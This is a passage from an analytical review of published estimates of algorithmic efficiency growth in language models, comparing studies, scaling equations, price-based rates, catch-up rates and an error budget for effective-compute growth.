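Cross-validation did little to narrow the range. The preferred version had a mean squared error of about 0.048, compared with 0.042 for the best version. Cross-validation measures how well an equation predicts loss, but an equation can predict loss well and still attribute too much of the improvement to compute or to methods, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods.

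A more direct comparison suggests that the preferred version's interval is too narrow. In an appendix, Ho and colleagues tracked how much compute later models needed to match two older ones, Megatron-LM and ALiBi. The compute needed halved every 11.7 months for Megatron-LM and every 16.6 months for ALiBi, which means efficiency grew by factors of 2.0 and 1.7 a year. Both rates fall below the preferred version's interval but within the pooled one. The researchers don't rely on this method because it uses few models and depends on the chosen level of performance.

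One rejected equation is relevant to the capability scores in later work because it uses total compute instead of separate terms for parameters and data. It gave halving times of 1 to 5 months, which means efficiency grows by a factor of 5 to about 4,000 a year. These estimates are so high because the exponent on compute is very small (0.004), which has the same effect as a very low k. Ho and colleagues describe the equation's predictions as far worse than those of any other version, but the errors they list for it (about 0.055) are lower than those for the versions with no progress in methods (0.057 to 0.065).

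Their theoretical objection is more convincing. An equation that uses only total compute treats a model with one parameter and 10²⁴ training tokens as equal to one with 10¹² parameters and 10¹² tokens. Nobody trains models like the first, but the ratio of training tokens to parameters still varied by more than five orders of magnitude across the models in the dataset.

The equation C = k ln F + b also contains only total compute, not how that compute is split between parameters and data. Comparing models within a family avoids much of this problem but not all of it, because developers often train every size on the same data. If Meta trained the LLaMA 3.1 models with 8 and 405 billion parameters on the same 15.6 trillion tokens, their compute differs by a factor of 51. Under the widely used Chinchilla scaling law, the larger model's loss is then 0.129 lower. If Meta had used the best balance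 of parameters and data at both levels of compute, the difference would be only 0.105. The small model is trained on far more data than is efficient for its size, so it performs worse than its compute would allow, and the estimated slope is about 23% too steep.

This calculation makes the low slope of LLaMA 3.1 harder to explain. If capability follows loss, correcting for the imbalance would lower k from 0.12 to about 0.10 and raise estimated effective-compute growth from a factor of 98 a year to about 280. But loss is only a rough guide to benchmark capability, and the scaling law's constants come from different training data. For a family whose largest model has too little data, the correction would raise k and lower the growth estimate.

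### When new methods help large models more

If a new method changes k, efficiency growth has no single value. Suppose that old methods follow C = k₁ ln F + b₁ and new ones follow C = k₂ ln F + b₂. To match a new model trained with F FLOP, a developer with the old methods needs more compute by a factor of

exp((b₂ − b₁) / k₁) × F^(k₂/k₁ − 1)

If the slopes are equal, the second factor is 1 and the gain is the same at every scale. If k₂ is instead 10% higher than k₁, and the new methods save a factor of 6 at 10²⁴ FLOP, they would save a factor of 3.8 at 10²² FLOP and 9.5 at 10²⁶ FLOP.

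In their 2025 study, Ho and colleagues assumed that the compute needed for a given capability falls at the same rate at all scales, because they had too little data to test for a difference. It might fall faster at 10²⁵ FLOP than at 10²¹. They call this assumption the most important shortcoming of their method.

Experiments can test this assumption by training old and new kinds of model under the same conditions, as Hans Gundlach and colleagues did for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. The figures here are from a revised version that cites work from September 2026. They replaced one component at a time in a transformer of 3.6 million parameters with an older or simpler alternative. Better placement of the normalisation step, which keeps the network's internal values stable, cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.87. The factor was 1.67 for a newer optimiser, 1.44 for a newer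 way of encoding word positions, and 1.17 for a newer activation function.

Multiplying the separate savings, including the one from replacing LSTMs, the previous standard networks, with transformers, gives a predicted total saving of 21.7 times. The measured total was 7.9 times, so multiplying overstates the saving by a factor of almost three.

The researchers then trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of similar sizes. They fitted the loss above an unavoidable level of 1.9 as a power of compute. The exponent was 0.093 for modern transformers and 0.089 for transformers with the components of 2017, so the newer components helped about equally at every size. For LSTMs it was 0.067. If a transformer's training compute grows tenfold, an LSTM's must grow about 24-fold (10 raised to the power 0.093/0.067) to match its loss, so the transformer's advantage grows by a factor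 of 2.4.

The change in how developers balance parameters and data also matters more at large scale. An influential 2020 rule led them to spend most of their extra compute on larger models. The Chinchilla rule, published in 2022, increases parameters and data about equally. The compute wasted under the older rule grows with scale.

Extrapolating the results to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the paper's figure for compute budgets in 2023, gives a 3,360-fold total saving in compute since 2012. The switch to transformers accounts for a factor of 352, the new balance of parameters and data for 3.7, and everything else for 2.6. The first two factors depend on the amount of compute used, and together they make up 88% of the gain in logarithmic terms. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total saving might be only about 20-fold.

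This is a very long extrapolation, since the largest transformer in the experiments used about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP by the 6ND formula, less than 1/60,000 of the target. When the researchers varied the gap between the exponents by 25% in each direction, keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total efficiency gain ranged from 485 to 35,860 times, or 1.8 to 2.6 times a year over 11 years. Scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain.

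That range does not account for some possible errors. Researchers have put far more effort into learning to scale transformers than LSTMs, so better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap. But the experiments used sequences of only 128 tokens, which probably hides some of the transformer's advantage on long texts.

The choice of equation may explain much of the disagreement with the 2024 study, in which Ho and colleagues estimated that transformers cut the compute needed by a factor of only 8.4 at 10²² FLOP (90% interval 4.2 to 19.5). They assumed that switching to transformers lowers the loss by the same percentage at every scale, so the estimated saving grows only slightly, to 9.6 at 10²⁵ FLOP.

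They also concluded that changes in the exponents had contributed little to progress, because a version in which all progress came from exponents drifting over time predicted losses about as badly as versions with no progress. But drift over time is different from a jump in the exponent when developers adopt a new architecture. The version with separate exponents for transformers predicted losses slightly better than the preferred one, so the 2024 results are compatible with scale-dependent gains from transformers.

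The two studies' totals would differ by a factor of about 60 if they covered the same period. Gundlach and colleagues compare their 3,360 with the 22,000 from Ho and colleagues' 2024 study, which is 6.5 times as large. But the 22,000 covers only 2014 to 2023, while the experiments use a 2012 baseline. Over the full 11 years, the 2024 study's halving time of 7.5 months would give about 200,000. The yearly growth factors are 3.0 for the 2024 study and 2.1 for the experiments, and the lower one is well within the pooled interval.

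Scale dependence also makes the estimated rate of efficiency growth depend on the model chosen for comparison. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives the example of a developer who invents nothing new but trains ever larger transformers with a mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network processes each token. Efficiency grows by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, which fall further behind as compute increases, but does not grow when measured against ordinary transformers, because the advantage over them stays at a factor of 2.

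Defining effective compute relative to a reference year gives a consistent basis for comparison, but the growth rate then depends on the year chosen. With LSTMs as the reference, part of the measured efficiency growth would disappear if training compute stopped growing. A laboratory with a fixed supply of chips could not obtain this part of the growth by improving its software, which matters for whether AI could accelerate its own development.

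Estimates for the years since 2023 largely avoid the LSTM problem because they compare transformers with other transformers. They could still have a similar problem if reinforcement learning helps large models more than small ones, a possibility that Gundlach and colleagues mention but do not test.

### A change in the trend in 2024

The frontier trend of 0.55 units a year is based on the assumption that progress has been linear since 2023. In the 2025 study, Ho and colleagues fitted a line with one bend, which rises by 0.352 units a year before April 2024 and 0.689 afterward. At a constant k, these slopes correspond to effective-compute growth of about 8 and 60 times a year. If training compute grew fivefold a year throughout, efficiency growth rose from 1.6 to 12 times a year.

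To test how reliably this method detects a real change, the researchers simulated benchmark data for models with known capabilities. The method flagged an acceleration if the later slope exceeded the earlier one by more than a set factor. When the simulated progress was steady, the method still flagged an acceleration in 38% of cases on average, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the data. False alarms are common partly because the fit can put the bend wherever chance makes the two slopes differ most.

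A method with this error rate provides only weak evidence. If an acceleration is as likely as not beforehand and the method never misses a real one, a positive result raises the probability only from 50% to 72% (1 / 1.38). The historical data didn't even produce a positive result, since the ratio of the slopes was 1.95, just below the threshold of 2.

Other data strengthen the case for an acceleration. Ho and colleagues cite METR's measurements of the length of tasks that models can complete. That length may have gone from doubling every seven months to doubling every four in 2024. This evidence isn't fully independent, because the two datasets share many models. Epoch AI's index shows a similar speedup, from 6 points a year for older models to 14 for reasoning models.

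An apparent bend in the trend line could also be a single jump. If early reasoning methods had the same effect as ten times more compute, they would have raised capability once, by about 0.39 units (0.168 × ln 10). Between April 2024 and the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, the faster trend added about 0.45 units more than the slower one would have, so a single jump could explain most of the difference. Later results count against this explanation. From GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, the best index score rose from 150 to 166 in about 13 months, whereas a return to the old trend would have added only 6 or 7 points.

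Faster growth in training compute is unlikely to explain the change. At k = 0.168, compute's annual growth factor would have had to rise about sevenfold, for example from 5 to 37.

The rise in estimated effective-compute growth from 8 to 60 times a year depends on k staying the same, for which there is little evidence. If k had doubled along with the trend, to 0.33, effective compute would have grown about 8 times a year both before and after the bend. If k had risen to 0.22, the later rate would be 23 times a year instead of 60. A higher k is plausible if larger models gain more from reinforcement learning. The LLaMA 3.1 family came out after the bend and has a lower slope than its predecessors, but it includes no reasoning models. To settle the question, researchers would need several reasoning models of different sizes with the same training recipe and known compute.

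### An S-curve or a clipped line

The S-shaped curve that turns capability into a benchmark score is also an assumption. Ho and colleagues started from a simpler idea, in which a score rises in a straight line with capability between 0 and 100% and is flat at both ends. They used the S-curve as a smooth version of this line and relaxed the assumption in an appendix.

Replacing the S-curve with a clipped straight line should barely change the fit to scores. With x = α × (C − D), the line 0.5 + 0.178x, clipped at 0 and 1, stays within about six percentage points of the S-curve everywhere. Epoch AI's newer method initially assumes noise of about ten points for a typical benchmark at a score of 50%, so a modest number of results would hardly be enough to tell which shape is right.

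But the shapes lead to very different compute estimates near the ceiling. The table converts the same rises in score into training compute, using a steepness of 4 and k = 0.168.

| Rise in score | Compute factor with the S-curve | Compute factor with the clipped line |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 80% | 7.9 | 12 |
| 80% to 95% | 10 | 3.5 |
| 95% to 99% | 12 | 1.4 |

Combining benchmarks reduces the problem, because a model near the ceiling on one test is often in the middle of the range on another. Multiplying all capability scores by the same factor also doesn't change the estimate of effective-compute growth, because the factor cancels out.

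If the scale is stretched unevenly, the error doesn't cancel, because k and s come from different parts of the scale. The LLaMA 3.1 models used to estimate k score between about 115 and 129 on Epoch AI's index, while the frontier has since moved from about 130 to 166. If the scale is accurate in the LLaMA models' range but exaggerates differences along the frontier by 10%, the true trend would be 0.50 units a year instead of 0.55, and effective compute would grow 20-fold a year instead of 26-fold.

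Comparing the two shapes also can't test the equation C = k ln F + b, because the fit to scores uses neither compute nor release dates. Both curves could match every score closely even if k were much lower at 10²⁶ FLOP than at 10²³. Mertens and colleagues found a lower slope for larger models, which may be because k falls as compute grows or because the compute figures for large closed models are poor.

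## How wide the published ranges are and which error is largest

The published rates describe different quantities over different periods, so the table below converts them to yearly factors and groups them by quantity. Most come from studies of training. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) instead estimated how fast it becomes cheaper to run a model that reaches a given score. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* combines both kinds of evidence.

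| Source | Period | Rate (times a year) | Interval or range | Errors the range covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Efficiency growth in training** | | | | |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2012–2023 | 2.1 | 1.8 to 2.6 | One extrapolated number, varied by 25% |
| The 2024 study of language models | 2012–2023 | 3.0 | 1.4 to 130 (90%) | Scatter and choice of equation |
| Mertens and colleagues | 2022–2025 | 3.5 | 1.4 to 11 | Difference between smaller and larger models |
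| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 2023–2025 | 6 | 1 to 50 | Scatter in b, and three values of k |
| Epoch AI's essay | Recent years | 10 | 2 to 50 (80%) | The author's overall judgement |
| **Efficiency growth in running models** | | | | |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2024–2025 | 3.2 | 1.5 to 6.8 (90%) | Scatter around the price trend |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | Mixed | 2.5 | 1.5 to 7.5 | Uncertainty across four pooled estimates |
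| **Catch-up rate** | | | | |
| Ho and colleagues (2025), direct method | 2023–2025 | 10 | 2 to 400 | Spread across ten capability bands |
| The MIRI study | 2023–2025 | 16 or 57 | 2 to 30,000 | Spread across score levels |
| **Effective-compute growth** | | | | |
| *From AGI to ASI* | Recent years | 10 | None given | None |
| Calculated from Ho and colleagues (2025) | 2023–2025 | 26 | 15 to 54 (95%) | Scatter in the frontier trend |

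The width of a range depends largely on how many errors it covers. The narrowest, 1.8 to 2.6, spans 0.16 orders of magnitude because the researchers varied only one number. The range from the 2024 study spans 1.96 orders of magnitude because it pools 15 equations. Giving more weight to studies with narrower ranges would therefore favour those that left out the most errors.

The central rates for training efficiency run from 2.1 to 10 times a year, and those for catch-up run from 10 to 57. The two groups of rates cover different periods as well as different quantities. Both catch-up studies start in 2023, while two of the lowest training-efficiency rates include data from 2012 onwards.

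The most recent estimate is from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026), in which Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI pooled the price-based rate of 3.2 with three training-based rates: 2.7 from the 2024 study, 2.5 from work on image recognition, and 1.1 for scale-independent gains in language models. His range of 1.5 to 7.5 is probably too narrow. For the 2024 study he used the preprint's figures, whose interval is much narrower than the published one. His sources also overlap, because the figure of 1.1 comes from experiments designed to explain the progress measured in the 2024 study.

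### Agreement near 3 times a year

Three of the rates are close: 3.0 in the 2024 study, 3.2 in the price study and 3.5 from Mertens and colleagues. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, argues that agreement of this kind is misleading. He compares the 2024 study and the price study with a guess of about 4 times a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and concludes that the three figures describe different things. Such close agreement would be strong evidence if it came from independent studies of the same quantity.

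Gundlach and colleagues collected archived prices per token from April 2024 to November 2025 and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark. They fitted the logarithm of this cost to the model's score and the date. They preferred open-weight models because anyone can host them, so competition should keep prices close to the hosts' costs. For these models, the cost of reaching a given score on GPQA Diamond fell by a factor of 4.6 a year, or 3.2 after adjusting for cheaper hardware.

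Comparing this with a reduction in training compute requires a conversion. Gundlach and colleagues note that a model's size is roughly proportional to the compute needed to run it, but only to the square root of the compute needed to train it. If developers cut running costs only by making models smaller, a factor of 3.2 in running costs would correspond to a factor of about 10 in training compute (3.2²). A factor of 3 in training compute, as in the 2024 study, would cut running costs by a factor of only 1.7. The conversion is rough, because developers often train small models on extra data and models differ in how much text they generate before answering. But if it is approximately right, the two studies' estimates are inconsistent.

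The price-based rate also depends heavily on the choice of models. Gundlach and colleagues estimated it from the 35 price records left after they removed every model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price. With all 72 records for open-weight models, the rate is 0.85 times a year (90% interval 0.43 to 1.7), which shows no clear progress. On a set of competition maths problems, the same change lowers the rate from 3.3 to 1.9. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that developers of the excluded models had other aims, such as speed. That is plausible, but the restriction also drops failures, which pushes the estimate up.

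The interval omits some smaller errors too. Gundlach and colleagues count a model again each time its price changes, so their data points are not independent. They assume that hardware costs fall by 30% a year, but the title of the source they cite refers to a 30% yearly improvement in performance per dollar. Using that figure would mean dividing the price trend by 1.3 instead of 1.43, which gives 3.5 instead of 3.2. Even without these problems, one standard error of the estimate is a factor of about 1.6, so a match to within 10% would involve some luck even if both studies measured the same thing.

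Byrnes accepts the figure of 3 for running costs but thinks distillation explains most of it. A commenter objected that distillation should give a one-time gain, after which small models improve only as fast as the large models they are distilled from. Byrnes replied that a better teacher lets a developer reach the same score with a smaller student, so the cost of that score keeps falling while the frontier advances. If he is right, the price study measures something close to a catch-up rate, and its figure of 3 would fall if frontier models stopped improving.

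Byrnes's objection to the 2024 study is that transformers perform better relative to older networks as compute grows, even if nobody improves their design. Another commenter pointed out that the study includes models with similar compute from different years, which should help separate the effect of more compute from that of better algorithms. Byrnes replied that he was only warning that people easily misread the result, not accusing the researchers of a mistake.

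He suspects that Amodei's figure counts some gains twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, its utilisation drops from 60% to 40% because the chips must exchange more data, and its engineers then restore it to 60%. The company could call this a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency, but its training compute already includes the extra operations. A commenter listed published utilisation figures of 30% in 2019, 46% in 2022 and about 40% in 2024, which make a gain that compounds every year unlikely.

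Byrnes also gives the example of nanochat, a small training project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, which matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, compared with about $43,000 in 2019. The cost fell by a factor of about 600 in seven years, or 2.5 a year. Byrnes guesses that this consists of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from running the training more efficiently on the chips, and 8 from better data. Only the algorithms and data reduce the number of operations, and together they give a factor of 40, or 1.7 a year. The faster fall in cost could therefore be mistaken for another confirmation.

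Those factors are guesses by Byrnes, who says he has no experience of training language models. He estimates that learning algorithms, apart from the transformer itself, have improved by less than a factor of 10 since 2018, or about 30% a year, but this leaves out data and most post-training. He relies on *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, and one of its authors commented that the paper covers only innovations up to mid-2023. It therefore excludes more recent optimisers and reinforcement learning.

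The studies also share researchers and data. Neil Thompson of MIT co-authored the 2024 study, the price study, the work by Mertens and colleagues and the experiments on older networks. Epoch AI supplied compute figures or benchmark results for several of the others. An error in a shared database or assumption could therefore affect more than one result, which makes the cluster of estimates near 3 weak evidence for that value. The estimate from Mertens and colleagues is the closest to a separate check on the 2024 study, because it also measures training efficiency but uses benchmark scores and more recent models. However, its range of 1.4 to 11 is too wide to make it a strong check.

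### An error budget for effective-compute growth

With a frontier trend s of 0.55 units a year and a slope k of 0.168, the formula exp(s / k) implies that effective compute grows by a factor of 26 a year. The table compares errors by changing one input at a time from these values. The last column gives the width of each range in orders of magnitude.

| Input changed | Values | Effective-compute growth (times a year) | Width |
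|---|---|---|---|
| Slope k, from different LLaMA families | 0.20 to 0.12 | 16 to 98 | 0.80 |
| Period used for the trend s | 0.42 to 0.689 | 12 to 60 | 0.70 |
| Trend s, 95% confidence interval | 0.45 to 0.67 | 15 to 54 | 0.57 |
| Benchmarks used for the trend s | 0.43 to 0.64 | 13 to 45 | 0.54 |
| Compute figures for the model families | k higher or lower by 12% | 19 to 41 | 0.35 |
| Yearly growth of score inflation | 0 to 0.10 units | 26 to 15 | 0.26 |

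The last two rows depend on assumptions. Correcting an apparent inconsistency in the compute figures for LLaMA 3.1 changes the slope by 12%. The table applies this change to the average slope, as if all three families had similar errors in the same direction. This is pessimistic, since an error in one family would move the average by only about 4%. For score inflation, the upper value of 0.10 units a year lies between the rates that the practice experiments imply for MMLU (0.07) and GSM8K (0.20) if the older and newer models were a year apart. A combined score should be less affected than a single benchmark.

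The range for k runs from the lowest to the highest of three estimates, while the confidence interval for s reflects scatter around a line, so combining them requires comparable distributions for both inputs. The interval for s corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.10 in ln s. For ln k, a standard deviation of 0.18 is a reasonable choice. It gives a 95% range of 0.12 to 0.24 for k, which is proportionally about as wide as the interval calculated from four model families and includes the slope of 0.22 from the regression on all models.

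No simulation is necessary for the combination. The exponent is s / k, so its logarithm is ln s − ln k. If the errors in the two logarithms are independent and normally distributed, their variances add:

√(0.10² + 0.18²) = 0.21

The central exponent is 3.27, with a 95% range of 2.2 to 4.9. That range corresponds to effective compute growing by a factor of between 9 and about 136 a year. Error in the slope, k, accounts for about three quarters of the variance in the logarithm of the exponent, and error in the trend, s, accounts for the rest. The two errors would matter equally if researchers knew k to within about 20%.

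Score inflation shifts the whole range downwards but adds little uncertainty compared with the error in k. If it grows by between 0 and 0.10 units a year, with every value equally likely, the central estimate falls from 26 to about 20, and the range becomes roughly 7 to 97. Growing reasoning effort would have the same effect if it added a similar amount to scores each year.

### Errors that overlap

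Adding every row of the table as a separate error would count some error twice. The scatter of frontier models around the trend partly reflects which benchmarks evaluators ran, so the confidence interval for s already includes some of the error from the choice of benchmarks. Counting both in full would widen the combined range from 9–136 to about 8–171. The effect is limited because the error in k is still the largest.

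The spread of slopes across the three families already covers much of the effect of errors in compute figures, because those errors are one reason the slopes differ. Regression dilution belongs in the error budget only if an analyst estimates k from a regression that includes poorly documented models.

The faster trend after April 2024 includes the reasoning models that appeared later that year, so an analyst who switches to the slower early trend and also subtracts the gains from longer reasoning removes some of those gains twice. It is better to treat the trend period as a choice and calculate a separate result for each period.

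Some errors cancel. A set of benchmarks that stretches the capability scale raises s and k together, so the calculation above overstates this part of the uncertainty by treating them as independent. The effects of contamination can also partly cancel, since it may inflate k as well as s.

Efficiency growth is effective-compute growth divided by the growth of training compute. If training compute grows by a factor of 5 a year, the range of 9 to 136 becomes 1.8 to 27. Epoch AI's 90% interval of 4 to 6 for compute growth barely widens this range, but it describes the models with the most compute. Dividing by the slower growth between GPT-4 and GPT-5 gives efficiency growth of 16 instead of 5.3. This difference of 0.49 orders of magnitude is almost as wide as the confidence interval for s. The choice of models used to measure compute is therefore a major source of error in efficiency growth,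 although it doesn't affect effective-compute growth.

### Three candidates for the largest error

Ho and colleagues attribute much of their uncertainty to k, and the error budget supports this. The 2024 study points instead to the choice of equation, since pooling 15 versions widened the interval from 0.77 to 1.96 orders of magnitude. The catch-up studies suggest that the result depends mainly on which models the analyst includes and which quantity they measure.

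The case that the choice of equation is the largest error is weaker than the two widths suggest, because nearly all of the extra width lies at the top. Pooling moved the lower end of the interval from 2.1 to 1.4 times a year, a shift of 0.18 orders of magnitude, and the upper end from 12 to about 130, a shift of 1.03. The researchers doubt the very fast rates. For someone who wants to know whether efficiency grew by at least 40% a year, the choice of equation makes little difference.

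Errors in the slope and errors in the equation also overlap. In the 2024 study, the exponents on parameters and data play the same role as k, and very small exponents give extreme rates. Both studies therefore depend on how much older methods would have gained from more compute, which nobody knows precisely. If k changes with scale, the error in k is an error in the equation.

Ho and colleagues' main estimate of frontier progress is 6 times a year, and the MIRI study's weighted mean for catch-up progress is 57 times a year, a gap of 0.98 orders of magnitude. The two studies use different capability scores and different models. Within their own data, Ho and colleagues found 6 at the frontier and a median of about 10 for catch-up with the direct method, a gap of only 0.22 orders of magnitude. On this evidence, most of the larger gap comes from the data and the averaging method, and less from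 the distinction between frontier and catch-up progress.

The distinction still matters despite that comparison. Mertens and colleagues conclude that better methods matter especially below the frontier, where they let developers build much smaller models that match older large ones. They found that industry-wide methods and developers' private methods contributed equally to these savings. The benefit of private methods showed up less in the most capable models than in small, efficient ones. These findings support the view that catch-up is faster, but they don't show how much faster.

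In catch-up studies, the choice of score level affects the result more than anything else. Among the levels the MIRI study gave any weight, the rates range from 9× to 30,000× a year, or 3.5 orders of magnitude. Taking the median instead of the weighted mean changes the result from 57× to 16× a year, or 0.55 orders of magnitude. Prices show a similar but smaller pattern. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of reaching the lowest range of GPQA Diamond scores fell by a factor of 1.7 a year, while the cost of reaching the highest fell by a factor of 31. Part of this difference is probably real, because developers work hardest on making recent capabilities cheaper. But the highest levels also have the shortest histories, which can easily produce extreme rates.

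### How the answer depends on the question

The largest error in expressing recent frontier progress as growth in compute comes from the slope used to convert scores into compute. The slope does not affect predictions of the next frontier score, which only extend the trend in scores. The main risk for those predictions is that the trend changes, as it may have done in 2024.

A regulator who wants to know how soon a small developer could match today's best models needs a catch-up rate, and the frontier value of k is of little use for that. The largest error in the catch-up rate comes from the choice of score levels and from the small number of models that set the records. For a historian of the period since 2012, the form of the equation matters most, because the data span several changes of architecture and a single slope can't describe them all.

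*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models whether AI could sustain its own acceleration with computing hardware and human staff fixed. In the model, this requires each doubling of cumulative research effort to at least double efficiency. Tadepalli estimates that research effort at leading laboratories grew by a factor of about 2.4 a year, so efficiency has to grow at least that fast. His pooled estimate of efficiency growth, a factor of 2.5 a year, is barely above that threshold. The model also requires AI to take over research tasks quickly enough, but he finds that efficiency is the more likely obstacle.

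Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of inputs from ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. Both conditions held in 49% of all combinations, in 0% of the fifth with the slowest efficiency growth, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Knowing the rate of efficiency growth exactly would remove 45% of the variance in the outcome, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. He warns that the 49% is not a probability that such an acceleration will happen.

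The gap between 2.1 and 3.0 times a year affects the answer here because the threshold lies between them, while the gap between 16 and 57 does not, since both are far above it. The choice of quantity is therefore crucial. The model requires the efficiency of running AI systems as researchers, but most published rates describe training. Tadepalli uses the training estimates only to supplement the price study, whose result falls below the threshold if it includes all open-weight models.

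### A forecast for September 2026

The MIRI study predicted that the compute needed for a given capability would fall 20-fold in the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. This interval spans two orders of magnitude, far more than the gap between the study's two main results of 16 and 57. The prediction draws on earlier work as well as the study's own results, and it leans slightly towards lower rates because of trends in the cost of running models.

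He started from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which was released on 29 September 2025 and scored 65.9 on the Artificial Analysis index. Epoch AI estimated its training compute at 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. He predicted that by 29 September 2026 the least compute used to train a model scoring at least 65 would be about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, with an 80% interval of 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴. The central estimate is about a quarter of the compute he had calculated for Qwen3-30B-A3B. By the standard formula, training a model with 3 billion active parameters on about 10.6 trillion tokens would take 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

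The study's critic forecast 3 × 10²³ FLOP for the same date, with an 80% interval of 6 × 10²² to 10²⁴. This implies a 13-fold fall, with a range of about 4-fold to 63-fold. He accepted the starting figures without checking them and assumed that the index would behave predictably over the year. He also expected the measured fall to overstate catch-up progress as he defines it, partly because later models are more likely to have been trained for the tests.

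Artificial Analysis has since revised its index, so a current score of 65 no longer marks the level in the forecast, and the forecast can't be checked against current scores. The cleanest solution would be to run the original ten benchmarks, with the original weights, on the most efficient small models released by the deadline. Another option is to find the model with the least training compute that matches DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp on the revised index. This is easier if the revised index includes DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, but it changes the question, because models that were equal on the old tests may differ on the new ones.

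Either method would also need reliable compute figures for small models, and a single wrong figure could determine the result. Even a clear result would leave much of the disagreement unresolved. If the compute needed had fallen only 3-fold, the record would be about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is within the author's interval but outside the critic's. If it had fallen 60-fold, the record would be about 6.3 × 10²² FLOP, within both intervals.
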